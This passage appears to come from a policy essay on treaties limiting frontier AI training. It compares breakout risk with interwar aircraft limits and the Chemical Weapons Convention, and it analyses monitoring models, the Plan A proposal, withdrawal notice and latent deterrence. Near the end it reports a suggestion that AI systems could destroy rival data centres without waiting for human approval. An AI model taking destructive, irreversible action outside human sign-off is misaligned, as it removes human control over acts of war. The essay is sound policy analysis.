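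These gains are modest compared with what a harsher rule could achieve. Scher and colleagues suggest that if governments dismantled the existing chips and the industry that makes them, a state might need a decade or more to rebuild what it needed for a breakout. But that would also end most of the civilian AI economy, and they were not convinced that the extra time justified that loss. For builders, premise 4 looks about half right. The draft's rules would stop a compliant state from advancing and might slow the fall in its breakout time, but as long as the large data centres stay open, they would probably delay a breakout by months rather than years.

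## How earlier treaties handled aircraft and chemicals

Governments have twice tried to limit the military use of a civilian industry whose military potential they could not remove. Between the world wars, they looked for ways to stop airliners from being turned into bombers, but these efforts failed. Since 1997, the Chemical Weapons Convention has banned chemical weapons in countries whose ordinary factories could make them. This ban has mostly held, although some states have broken it.

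### Limits on German aircraft, 1922–26

The Treaty of Versailles denied Germany an air force but left it free to run airlines, so the Allies had to decide which aircraft counted as civil. At first they mainly limited how many aircraft Germany could have. Their control commission let Germany keep 145 former military aircraft for civil use and blocked most new construction until Germany had handed over the rest.

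The commission had already grown suspicious of one airline because 62 aircraft seemed far too many for its few routes. Vocke (1981) explains in *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934* that the airline needed spare aircraft because its worn-out engines kept failing. But the German army also borrowed airline aircraft for courier and observation flights during unrest and received regular lists of their locations, so the fleet belonged to a struggling business and also served as a small military reserve.

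The ban on German aircraft construction ended in May 1922, and the Allies replaced it with a technical definition of military aircraft. According to *German Air Traffic* (1922), in New Zealand's *Evening Post*, they treated an aeroplane as military if it could climb to 4,000 metres, fly at 170 kilometres an hour or carry more than 600 kg, roughly the weight of six people with luggage. They also limited fuel, and therefore range. Germany had to declare its aircraft factories, register every pilot and pupil, and keep no more spare engines than its civil aircraft needed. An Allied Committee of Guarantee would check compliance.

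The 1922 rules were much like a cap on training runs. Regardless of the owner's intentions, they limited measurable properties that a military user would want.

German manufacturers complained that nobody could yet clearly distinguish civil from military aircraft. Their association's director, quoted in the Daily Telegraph's *German Aircraft*, added that the limits made flying more dangerous, because a pilot needs about a third of the engine's power in reserve for bad weather. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but an underpowered airliner does endanger its passengers.

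The Allies were supposed to revise the limits every two years as aircraft improved. They missed the first revision, due in 1924, despite a German reminder, and changed almost nothing in 1925. Airlines elsewhere were buying better aircraft, so the same limits became more restrictive each year. German companies opened factories abroad, and German aircraft that exceeded the limits flew over Germany with Swedish, Swiss or Italian registrations. German engineers therefore kept gaining the experience that the rules were meant to deny them.

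Germany could also put pressure on France over the rules. *Time* reported that Germany had retaliated by closing its frontier to French aeroplanes and confiscating any that had to land on its soil. France wanted shorter routes to central Europe, and *French Air Routes* (1926) reported that its air minister hoped a deal would open the direct route from Paris to Prague. In May 1926 the Allies gave up the performance limits.

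The agreement that replaced them, which the United Nations treaty collection reproduces, banned armour and any fittings for guns, bombs or bombsights. An aircraft that resembled a modern fighter needed a special licence, which the government could grant only for races and record attempts. The Committee of Guarantee withdrew, and because large transport aircraft needed no such licence, Germany could build an airliner of any size as long as it was unarmed.

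Germany had been training military pilots secretly in the Soviet Union since 1925. After Hitler took power in January 1933, it built an air force quickly, and Erhard Milch, the former head of Lufthansa, ran much of the work. Many of the first bomber units flew a version of the Ju 52, which Lufthansa used as an airliner. Hitler announced the new air force in March 1935, and the other powers protested but did not make him disband it. The breakout took about two years, and foreign governments knew a good deal about it at the time. Stricter aircraft limits might have slowed it down, but they would still have needed a government willing to enforce them.

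### Airliners at the Disarmament Conference

By 1932 the worry about converted airliners extended well beyond Germany. *World police for world peace* (Holman, 2009) describes a widespread British belief that the next war would open with a "knock-out blow", in which bombers would destroy cities and force a surrender within days or weeks. In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister, warned Parliament that "the bomber will always get through". In the same speech he spoke favourably of abolishing air forces and putting civil aviation under international control, though without much hope.

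He linked the two because, if air forces were abolished, the country with the most airliners would be the strongest air power. P.R.C. Groves, a retired brigadier-general, had pointed this out in 1922. Groves also wanted the British government to hedge by subsidising its airlines so that they could supply a huge bomber fleet in wartime.

At the Geneva Disarmament Conference, France proposed that only international bodies be allowed to own transport aircraft above a certain empty weight. Under the plan, set out in the League of Nations' *Memorandum Relating to the French Delegation's Proposals* (1932), companies would fly the aircraft on routes that those bodies approved, and the League could requisition the whole fleet for use against an aggressor. The memorandum leaves the weight limit as "x" tons, and according to a footnote, a limit on engine power might be necessary too.

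The plan would have left a lot of latency in place. The international bodies would have divided their orders for new aircraft among the member states according to industrial capacity, so the large countries would have kept their factories and skilled workers. Many of the aircraft would also have stood on airfields in those countries, where the government could seize them much as a host government could seize a foreign company's data centre.

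In 1934 the British internationalist Philip Noel Baker proposed a League police force of about a thousand fighters to stop converted airliners. It would cost up to £20 million a year, a fifth of what Europe spent on its air forces. The main bases would be in smaller countries such as Sweden, where no great power could easily seize them, and detachments at airfields across Europe would watch for attempts to convert airliners. He thought fighters would be enough, because once governments had disbanded their air forces, the only enemy would be converted airliners, which were slower and worse armed. Noel Baker accepted a very short L(K) and tried to make R(K) even shorter. He was probably right about the airliners, which by the late 1930s could not keep up with good military aircraft.

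The technical talks made little progress, and the political talks went worse. In October 1932 the rapporteur on air forces recorded that the conference's Air Commission had not agreed on which air weapons were offensive (de Madariaga, *Report Submitted to the Bureau on the Question of Air Forces*, 1932). When Anthony Eden argued in February 1933 that abolishing air forces required control of civil aviation, the American delegate replied that his country's geography made such control neither feasible nor desirable (*Regulation of Aviation*, 1933). In April, Argentina, Canada, Japan and the United States declared international control unacceptable outside Europe (Hansard, 1934). Britain weakened its own case by proposing to abolish bombers except for police work in remote regions, which caused an outcry (*War from Air*, 1933).

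Germany left the conference in October 1933. By June 1935 Eden saw no point in pressing to resume the talks without a wider understanding first, as he told Parliament (Hansard, 1935).

The Geneva proposals failed more for political reasons than technical ones. The French plan would have put all large transport aircraft under international ownership, so nobody would have had to tell a bomber from an airliner. But governments had to trust the League with those aircraft and believe that it would use them against an aggressor, and too few did. The technical line between civil and military aircraft mattered more in the earlier German failure, because the limits went out of date and companies evaded them by moving abroad.

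### A ban on purposes, with limits on quantities

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. It counts all toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them as weapons, unless the owner intends them for a permitted purpose and holds types and amounts that fit that purpose. A waterworks may therefore keep chlorine to treat water, even though a bomb containing chlorine is illegal.

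Inspectors cannot see intentions, so the convention also sorts chemicals into three schedules according to how dangerous they are and how much civilian industry uses them. WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) sets out the criteria and the kinds of inspection. The main rules are:

| Category | Example | Civilian use | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Little or none | At most one tonne per country of all such chemicals together, for research, medicine or protection |
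| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas | Moderate, for example in inks | Plants declare amounts above 1 kg to 1 tonne a year, depending on the chemical; inspections start at ten times that |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Very large, for example in plastics | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year; inspections start above 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of products | Very large | Plants generally declare production above 200 tonnes a year and may face inspection |

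An inspector at an ordinary plant checks whether the plant matches its declaration and whether anyone is making Schedule 1 chemicals there. The visit may last only a day, and the plant usually gets two to five days' notice. The company keeps its equipment, chemists and ingredients, so a country with a large chemical industry can comply fully with the Chemical Weapons Convention and still be able to make chemical weapons.

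The Chemical Weapons Convention bars a state from keeping a useful stockpile. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States about 28,000. Each may now keep at most one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals. A cheating state would have to produce weapons in bulk, protect its workers, fill munitions, store them safely and train troops. A country with a large chemical industry could perhaps do all this in months, but it would need many people and several kinds of site.

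The convention provides challenge inspections for suspicions about undeclared places. Any member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) runs the inspections, and its executive council can stop one only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. The accused state can cover sensitive equipment and can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country before letting them into the site.

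No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2020) discusses a question from the disarmament expert Paul Walker, who asked why the United States bombed suspected Syrian sites in 2018 if it knew enough about them to request an inspection. The risk of a failed inspection is probably part of the answer. A state can move much of the evidence in 108 hours, and if inspectors find nothing, the accuser has revealed some of its intelligence and made its opponent look innocent.

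### The record since 1997

The OPCW has verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons, according to *OPCW missions and resilience*, an article by the protective-equipment maker Ouvry. Destruction took much longer than planned, and the United States finished in 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. Membership is nearly universal. NTI's *Organization for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW)* lists only three states that have stayed out and one that has signed but not ratified.

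Syria is the worst known violator of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It joined in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. But AFP's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020) reports that OPCW investigators found the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine on a village in March 2017. Until 2018 the OPCW had no team to identify who was responsible for such attacks.

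Syria, a member state, concealed chemical weapons for more than ten years, and inspectors found them only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. The undeclared weapons they found in May 2026 included rockets of the type used at Ghouta (Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026)). In August they confirmed that the new authorities had destroyed 42 aerial bombs from Assad's undeclared stock (Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026)). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes this as the first such destruction since 2014.

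Britain also accused Russia of using a Novichok nerve agent in an attempted murder in Salisbury in 2018, which Russia denied. Members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 the following year, though they were already illegal under the general ban. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 110th Session* (October 2025) describes the growing number of alleged chemical attacks worldwide as a great concern.

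These are serious failures, but neither began in a civilian factory. Syria already had a chemical weapons programme when it joined the treaty, and Novichok agents came from a Soviet one. Germany, Japan and many other countries with large chemical industries have had the latency for almost thirty years, and no evidence has emerged that they used it to build a stockpile. A hidden stockpile is possible, as Syria showed, but harder to keep secret in a country with a free press.

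### Which of the conditions AI meets

The main reason for this restraint is probably that chemical weapons are of little use to a modern army. Troops with masks and suits can survive an attack, the wind may blow the gas back, and conventional missiles are more dependable. Syria used gas mostly against people without masks or suits. This explanation fits Davis's observation that few states with chemical latency had ever made the weapons.

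It is much less clear that a forbidden AI model would be worth so little. A model slightly over a cap might be worth little if Horowitz and Kahn are right that the value of AI rises gradually with performance. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rest partly on both sides accepting that they are equal and vulnerable, but he warns that a race that might end in a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable reason for restraint. The leader might not even accept monitoring, since warning its rival would weaken its advantage.

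The need for bulk also helps to protect the chemical ban. Frontier training similarly needs very large data centres, so a breakout by an adopter or an adapter would be slow and conspicuous. A builder, however, already has those data centres running. If the agreement required slow connections between chips, people on site would at least see the builder replacing them. Without that requirement, the main sign of a breakout could be a change in what the chips compute, and the product would be a file that fits on a few disks.

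A third condition is that victims can respond in time. A country threatened with gas can issue masks and retaliate with other weapons, and an attack leaves casualties and samples that investigators can test. AI has no defence equivalent to the gas mask, and a government could use a forbidden model for research or planning for months without leaving anything a foreign laboratory could analyse. Another builder could resume frontier work as soon as it learned of the breakout, but it would start late.

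The chemical industry also lost very little. Schedule 1 chemicals have almost no market, and joining the convention protected trade, because members may not sell Schedule 2 chemicals to countries outside it. A cap on training, however, would forbid the products that AI companies most want to sell. In this respect AI looks more like German aviation in 1922, when airlines wanted the same speed and carrying capacity that worried the Allies. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would at least bind the leading countries as well as the weaker ones, whereas the Allies imposed limits only on a defeated enemy.

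A fixed cap on AI training would also go out of date. The German limits became stricter in effect as aircraft improved elsewhere, but a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would become looser as training methods improved. If methods kept tripling in efficiency each year, a run at the cap after three years could produce what had taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. A ban on research would slow this, but the parties would still need to lower the cap from time to time, and the Allies' record with a two-yearly review is not encouraging. The chemical convention copes better with new inventions because it bans chemicals by purpose, including those nobody has listed yet. The general ban on superintelligence in the draft by Scher and colleagues serves a similar function.

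The chemical record may also be the wrong standard for AI, because one successful breakout could do far more harm than a hidden chemical stockpile. Syria's violations of the Chemical Weapons Convention were terrible for the victims, but the convention has survived them because they gave Syria no power over the other members. If a forbidden AI model gave its owner lasting dominance, the first successful violation would end the agreement and might leave nobody able to punish the violator.

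Small risks add up over time. If two builders each have a 2% chance of a successful breakout in any year, the chance that neither succeeds over twenty years is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. A chemical treaty with that record would count as a fair success, since most members would have obeyed it throughout, but an AI agreement would more likely than not have failed at its main task of preventing any breakout.

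The 2% figure is invented, and the premise about lasting dominance is unproven. But the comparison suggests that governments should want a much larger margin between L(K) and R(K) for AI than they have accepted for chemical weapons. The comparison is a weaker reason for having no agreement, because without one the same builders would be free to race openly for the same prize.

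## What monitoring and response time can do about the remaining latency

Even if the rules in the draft by Scher and colleagues worked as intended, a leading builder could probably break out in 4–15 months. The remaining question for premise 4 is whether R(K), the time other states need to detect a breakout and act, can stay shorter than L(K) for as long as the agreement lasts.

### Catching a leader that has stopped

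Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, makes this comparison in the model behind the earlier estimate that a follower can need 12 months to close a six-month lead. The leader and the follower start with a capability gap G between them. The follower's own research adds an amount a to its capability each month. The follower also learns from the leader's advances, which closes a fraction δ of the remaining gap each month. If the leader halts, the gap shrinks at a rate of a + δG, quickly at first and then more slowly. In the simplest version, where a and δ stay constant, the gap reaches zero after

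T* = (1/δ) ln(1 + δG/a)

months. The ratio δG/a compares what the follower gains from the leader's ideas at the moment of the halt with what it gains from its own research.

Suppose this ratio is 3.9 and δ is 0.132. The catch-up time is then ln(4.9)/0.132, or 12 months. Just before the halt, the follower was moving fast enough to cover the gap in six months. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would need only those six months, because it would not slow down when the leader stopped.

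Gan fitted a fuller version of the model to the six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time, both taken from the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that writes scenarios about AI. In that version, better AI models speed up research and compute doubles every six months, although doubling the compute speeds up research by only about 40%. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from the leader. That share is the value the model needs to reproduce the two assumed figures, and nobody has measured it.

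An agreement could try to slow either the follower's learning from the leader or the follower's own research. In the fuller model, halving the rate of learning lengthens the catch-up time to 14.9 months, and cutting the speed of research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months. Better security at the leader's laboratories would help slow the learning, and limits on hardware would help slow the research.

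### What monitoring must achieve, and at what price

A government will keep an agreement voluntarily only if complying is worth at least as much to it as cheating. In Gan's example, each government gets a payoff of c = 2.5 if both pause, b = 3.2 if it breaks out and the other does not respond in time, and r = 1.0 if both race. A government that waits while its rival advances gets 0.6. Both governments prefer a joint pause to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

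Suppose that inspectors would discover a breakout at an average rate of m findings a month, and that the response window is w months. They then discover it in time with probability 1 − e^(−mw). A cheat that they catch ends up in a race and gets r, while one that they miss gets b. Complying is at least as good as this gamble if

c ≥ e^(−mw) × b + (1 − e^(−mw)) × r,

which rearranges to

m ≥ (1/w) × ln((b − r)/(c − r)).

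With these payoffs the logarithm is 0.383, so a 12-month window calls for about 0.032 findings a month.

Monitoring also has to be worth its price. If each country pays η for every unit of m, it will join only if the cost is no more than it gains from a pause compared with a race, so

m ≤ (c − r)/η.

Gan sets η at 27, which makes the upper limit 0.056 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only while the window is at least 6.89 months long. If the leader can restart at once, the window for a breakout by the follower is the whole catch-up time, which falls during the pause:

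| Months into the pause | Catch-up time in months | Findings a month needed | Can cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | No |

Cooperation is supportable until month 18.9. At half the monitoring cost, it is supportable until month 31.8, when too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart. At twice the cost, it is never supportable. If the leader takes two months to restart, cooperation is supportable only until month 10.9. If both countries also commit to the same safety research, and each can verify the other's, it is supportable until month 25.5, because a safer pause is worth more to both.

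Gan calls the inputs illustrative and says no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control, so these dates are not forecasts. He also treats passing the frozen frontier as a decisive win for a follower, but in his simulation a leader that waits out the full 36 months still reaches the final milestone first. The conclusion that the window shrinks as compute grows is more reliable than the dates.

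Deterrence is also a low standard. At the minimum level of monitoring needed for deterrence, inspectors discover only 32% of breakouts in time, and the other 68% succeed. This monitoring deters a government that weighs the odds as the model assumes, but it would usually fail to stop one that tried anyway. Even a 10% success rate is lenient for a technology where one success might be irreversible, and holding breakouts to that rate would take six times as much monitoring. At the start of the pause, both countries would accept that expense only if monitoring cost less than a third of what the example assumes.

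Cheating may also be hard to deter, because the punishment is a race, which the victim could fear more than losing. With the payoffs above, restarting is worth 1.0 and waiting 0.6, so the threat to restart is credible. But in the scenario behind the model, a race has an 80% chance of catastrophe. A government that believed this figure would rather wait, and its rival would know it. The fear that persuades a government to sign could therefore stop it from answering a breakout. When Gan puts the scenario's risks into the game, the threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation can be supported only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

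### Civilian growth during a pause

Under an agreement that spares the civilian economy, much of the growth in compute would come from companies buying chips to serve their customers, which the rules would allow. An inspector who compared the two countries' best models after two years would find the same gap as on the day of signing, even though the time needed to close it had halved. Inspectors therefore need to track the stock of chips as closely as they track the models.

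The rate of growth makes a large difference. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the last date for cooperation in Gan's main example falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9. He also gives a simpler formula for two rivals with equal models and equal compute. If a breakout becomes decisive after as much progress as a full-speed programme would have made in the first 12 months, the window at month d of the pause is

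w(d) = (1/γ) × ln(1 + (e^(12γ) − 1) × e^(−γd)),

where γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, half that of compute. With compute doubling every six months, the window shrinks from 12 months to the critical 6.89 by month 12.4. If compute doubled only every two years, and the window still started at 12 months, that would take until about month 41. With no growth at all, the window would stay at 12 months.

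A freeze on the stock of chips could therefore stop this part of the decline without closing any data centres. Companies could keep running, adapting and selling permitted models, so the economy would still thrive by the standard set earlier. Customers would notice the freeze, though, because the capacity to run AI agents could grow only through more efficient software. Some of that software would also reduce the compute needed for training, so breakout time would keep falling, but more slowly.

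Close rivals start with less time. In Gan's model, a follower that is six months behind, has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. Deterring that follower takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, which is more than the two countries would pay for at the assumed cost. At half that cost, they could begin an agreement.

The cost of monitoring therefore matters a lot, and it may be modest. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, put the initial monitoring hardware at single-digit billions of dollars. It would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

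### Plan A

That proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a recommendation written as a scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It would delay superintelligence to 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and let capability rise together under a common ceiling. They pause in 2035 at about the level of the best human experts and restart in 2040. The stock of chips grows enormously in the meantime, because the plan is meant to get much of the permitted progress from more hardware and to hold back better algorithms.

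Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, describes the monitoring in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The two governments would jointly control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side's auditors can inspect. The equipment for this would take one or two years to develop. The planners expect to locate 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in enormous data centres and sales records can help trace the rest.

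Monitoring of this kind would be far more intensive than the minimum in Gan's example, where inspectors take an average of 31 months to discover a breakout. If auditors inside the data centres took one month on average, a breakout lasting 5.74 months would have about a 0.3% chance (e^(−5.74)) of going undetected. Growth in compute would then be tolerable for several years, as long as breakout still took months.

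The chips that nobody locates are a separate problem. At the end of 2025, 1.5% of the world's AI compute was about 200,000 H100-equivalents. If a state could use all of them together, it could finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about five months. Astral Codex Ten reports the planners' estimate that a secret project with the missing 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, and a decisive strategic advantage. That would take much longer because it requires years of research on a small share of the world's chips, whereas the five-month run would use a known method. A hidden project could therefore exceed a cap on training long before it threatened anyone's survival.

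The 98.5% figure is a forecast, and current experience with export controls gives some cause for concern. C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined public records of diverted chips and concluded that the records almost certainly understate the true number. Governments with access to manufacturers' own records and to each other's data centres should do much better than outside researchers using public documents, but they would also be looking for chips that another government wanted to hide.

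### The critics' case for fewer chips

Tom Davidson thinks Plan A's growing stock of chips could make a breakdown of the deal much more dangerous. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he calculates that compute would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the deal collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be 25 times as fast as it would have been without the delay. After a collapse in 2040, following four tenfold increases, it would be 5⁴, or about 600, times as fast, so what would have taken a year could take a day.

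This would defeat even very good monitoring. Inspectors who took an average of one month to discover a breakout would miss about 79% of breakouts that lasted only a week. Under the plan, companies would also publish the algorithms they discover, including those regulators forbid anyone to use, so a state that broke the deal could start using them at once.

The planners propose "mutually assured compute destruction". America's data centres would be somewhere China could easily destroy them, such as Mongolia, and China's would be in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working without regular encrypted messages from the other. The 1946 plan to spread nuclear plants across countries was similar, but it relied on countries having matching plants rather than on their ability to destroy each other's.

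Davidson doubts that a government would carry out the threat. Nuclear deterrence succeeds when nobody attacks, but here a state that discovers a breakout has to attack, knowing that it will lose its own data centres in return. The exchange may also leave it weaker relative to its rival. By his figures, Plan A would leave China with about half as much compute as the United States in 2040, but only a tenth as much if both countries lost everything except the chips they had put in storage, so China's leaders might well prefer to race. He suggests that highly reliable AI systems could destroy the data centres without waiting for human approval, but a false alarm would then be extremely expensive.

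Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A, and he accepts that extra hardware has a safety benefit, because developers could use large models whose reasoning people can read. He would still begin by banning new data centres and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if they needed them, but few would agree to destroy chips their economies had come to depend on. This is a good argument for starting with a freeze. The main drawback is that better software, unlike hardware, leaks to secret projects.

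In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic proposed going further and destroying many of the existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them. He thought rebuilding the supply chain and training advanced models again would take 10–20 years, enough time to revive a failed agreement. One of the scenario's authors replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that 100,000 hidden chips would matter far more in a world where hardly anyone else had any. The critic answered that hidden chips would probably wear out after about five years of use and that spies would probably find the project using them.

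Like the similar option that Scher and colleagues considered, this would end most of the civilian AI economy, so it can't refute premise 4, though a freeze could. Another participant in the discussion would heavily restrict the supply of chips but leave algorithms alone, and guessed that this could gain 15–30 years. The guess depends on how much capability developers could get from the chips they already had.

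### Notice of withdrawal

A state can also leave an agreement openly. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Lennart Finke recommends that a departing state give four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the agreement that was once far behind but now has enough chips to match the permitted limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The members would need to be free to resume work in time to stay ahead, and the fastest large data centre so far took about four months to build. Four months is fairly short for a treaty. The 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms required six months, the Paris climate agreement requires a year, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years.

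Finke chose the four-month notice period to protect the state that leaves, but it also protects the states that stay. If a leading builder needs at least three months to train its next model and cannot start until the notice expires, its rivals have about seven months from the announcement. In practice they have somewhat less, because the builder can assemble staff and plan the run during the notice period. A rival builder can do the same. Four months' notice does little for an adapter that needs two years or more.

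A notice period for withdrawal is useful only if the departing state waits it out. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it was due to take effect. When it withdrew again in 2003, it claimed that it had to give only one more day's notice. Drafters of an AI agreement could avoid this by restarting the full notice period with every new announcement.

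A fixed term creates a similar problem for all members at once. Finke proposes five years, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the limits. If the members then failed to agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Companies that expected it to end could spend the final year preparing to race. But a secret breakout gains less as a known end date approaches, because a rival will soon be free to resume work.

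### Whether latency on both sides is stabilising

If two builders could break out equally fast, each might hold back because it knew the other would follow. In 1984, the disarmament advocate Jonathan Schell proposed a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers would dismantle their warheads but keep the ability to rebuild them, so that an aggressor would still have to expect retaliation.

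The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann calls this latent deterrence. In *The Logic of Latent Nuclear Deterrence*, he distinguishes three ways in which it can work:

| Mechanism | The threat | Nuclear example | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation | "If you do this, we will build the weapon" | Egypt's president said in 1961 that Egypt would get the bomb if Israel built one | Resuming frontier work if a rival does |
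| Delayed attack | "We will build it and then use it against you" | Japan, which could probably have a crude bomb within a year | Building a model and using it against the rival |
| Doubt | "We may already have it" | Iraq in 1991, when American commanders wondered whether it had a bomb | Letting rivals suspect a secret project |

Gan's model relies on resuming frontier work as the response, and two builders could credibly threaten to do so as long as neither feared the race too much. Delayed attack is less promising. A country under invasion may fight for years, long enough to build a bomb, but a rival with a much better AI model might use the delay to get further ahead. Relying on doubt would undermine the agreement, because inspections are meant to remove it.

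The nuclear evidence is mixed. Fuhrmann (2025), in *U.S. Allies and Adversaries Are Attempting Nuclear Deterrence without Weapons*, draws on 20 case studies and statistical models. He finds that if their programmes look restrained, countries with enrichment or reprocessing plants face fewer crises and their adversaries are less likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Countries that seem determined to build a bomb get less reliable protection and risk an attack on their plants. In April 2025 he wrote that Iran had the technology for latent deterrence but that some American and Israeli officials believed it wanted the bomb. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites two months later.

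A country that builds AI would have similar trouble convincing its rivals that it was restrained. Whatever its intentions, it would have huge data centres and people who had trained frontier models. Inspections could reassure rivals about how the chips were being used that week, but not about the government's plans for the following year.

Schelling thought that latency on all sides would make a disarmed world more dangerous. In a passage that First Things (2009) reprinted, he predicted that a dozen or more countries would keep "hair-trigger mobilization plans" to rebuild their weapons and would choose targets in advance so they could strike other countries' nuclear facilities first. In any crisis, each country would fear that another had already begun rebuilding, and the first to get a few weapons could use them to stop the rest.

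How far his warning applies to AI again depends on whether the value of a better model rises gradually. If it does, a government that hears a rumour of a breakout can safely wait for the inspectors' report. If a lead of a few weeks could be decisive, the government can't safely wait, and a growing stock of chips would leave it even less time to check.

Agreed rules for responding might reduce the panic. In a paper for Brookings (2012), Michael O'Hanlon argued that any treaty abolishing nuclear weapons would need clear rules on how the major powers might rearm after a violation. An AI agreement could likewise specify what evidence would release the other members from their limits and how far they could then go, for instance until they matched the violator's capability. They would spend less time arguing after discovering a violation, which would shorten R(K), and would have less reason to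 respond on suspicion alone.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely on a harsher response in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, at first covertly and in the extreme case by attacking data centres. They expect this threat to deter such bids and call the arrangement "mutual assured AI malfunction". A threat of sabotage has an advantage over a threat to restart, because stopping a rival from finishing can take far less time than winning a race.

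But sabotage needs early detection as much as a restart does, and it could easily hit a state that had done nothing wrong, because a data centre that serves customers may look like one that trains a forbidden model. It can also damage the agreement it is meant to enforce. As with the strikes on Iran, an attack on a builder's data centres might delay one breakout but end the inspections that would reveal the next. Sabotage is probably more useful as a last resort to enforce an agreement than as a replacement for one.

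### States with little latency of their own

All these responses favour states that already have a capability they can use as a threat. Fuhrmann contrasts Japan, which can make large amounts of fissile material, with Poland, which has neither enrichment nor reprocessing and would struggle to convince anyone that it could soon have a bomb. He thinks Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are unlikely to find latent deterrence useful any time soon.

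Estonia would be in the same position under an AI agreement. If a builder broke out, Estonia could not resume frontier work, because it has never done any, and it could not realistically sabotage a data centre in another part of the world. It would depend on the other builder to respond. That builder would act in its own interest, and the two might agree to raise the limit together. Some countries without frontier laboratories have other leverage. The Netherlands makes the machines that print advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. They could refuse to supply a violator, though this would do little about the chips it already had.

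A large capability gap between the builders gives the leader more time to respond, but it may leave the follower with less to gain from cooperating. In Gan's main example, each side expects half of the strategic control that would follow a race. If the leader instead expects 60% and the follower 40%, a breakout becomes more tempting to the follower, and the last date for cooperation falls from month 18.9 to month 2.9. The follower would then need another reason to cooperate, such as trade or access to chips.

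Plan A offers other countries data centres on their own territory, access to the permitted models and a share of the wealth that AI creates. But Astral Codex Ten describes these countries as observers without much of a vote, and their participation as not strictly necessary. The offer would also spread latency. By Davidson's figures, countries other than the United States and China would have 45% of the world's AI compute in 2040, up from 12% before the deal. Many would at first only host the chips, but some would learn to use them on their own.

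If Europe caught up with the frontier, for example, its data centres would have to be within reach of both the United States and China. Davidson assumes that each country could reach some of them. The United States could then destroy only part of Europe's compute and would have to trust China to destroy the rest. If China and Europe broke the agreement together, the United States might be unable to stop them.
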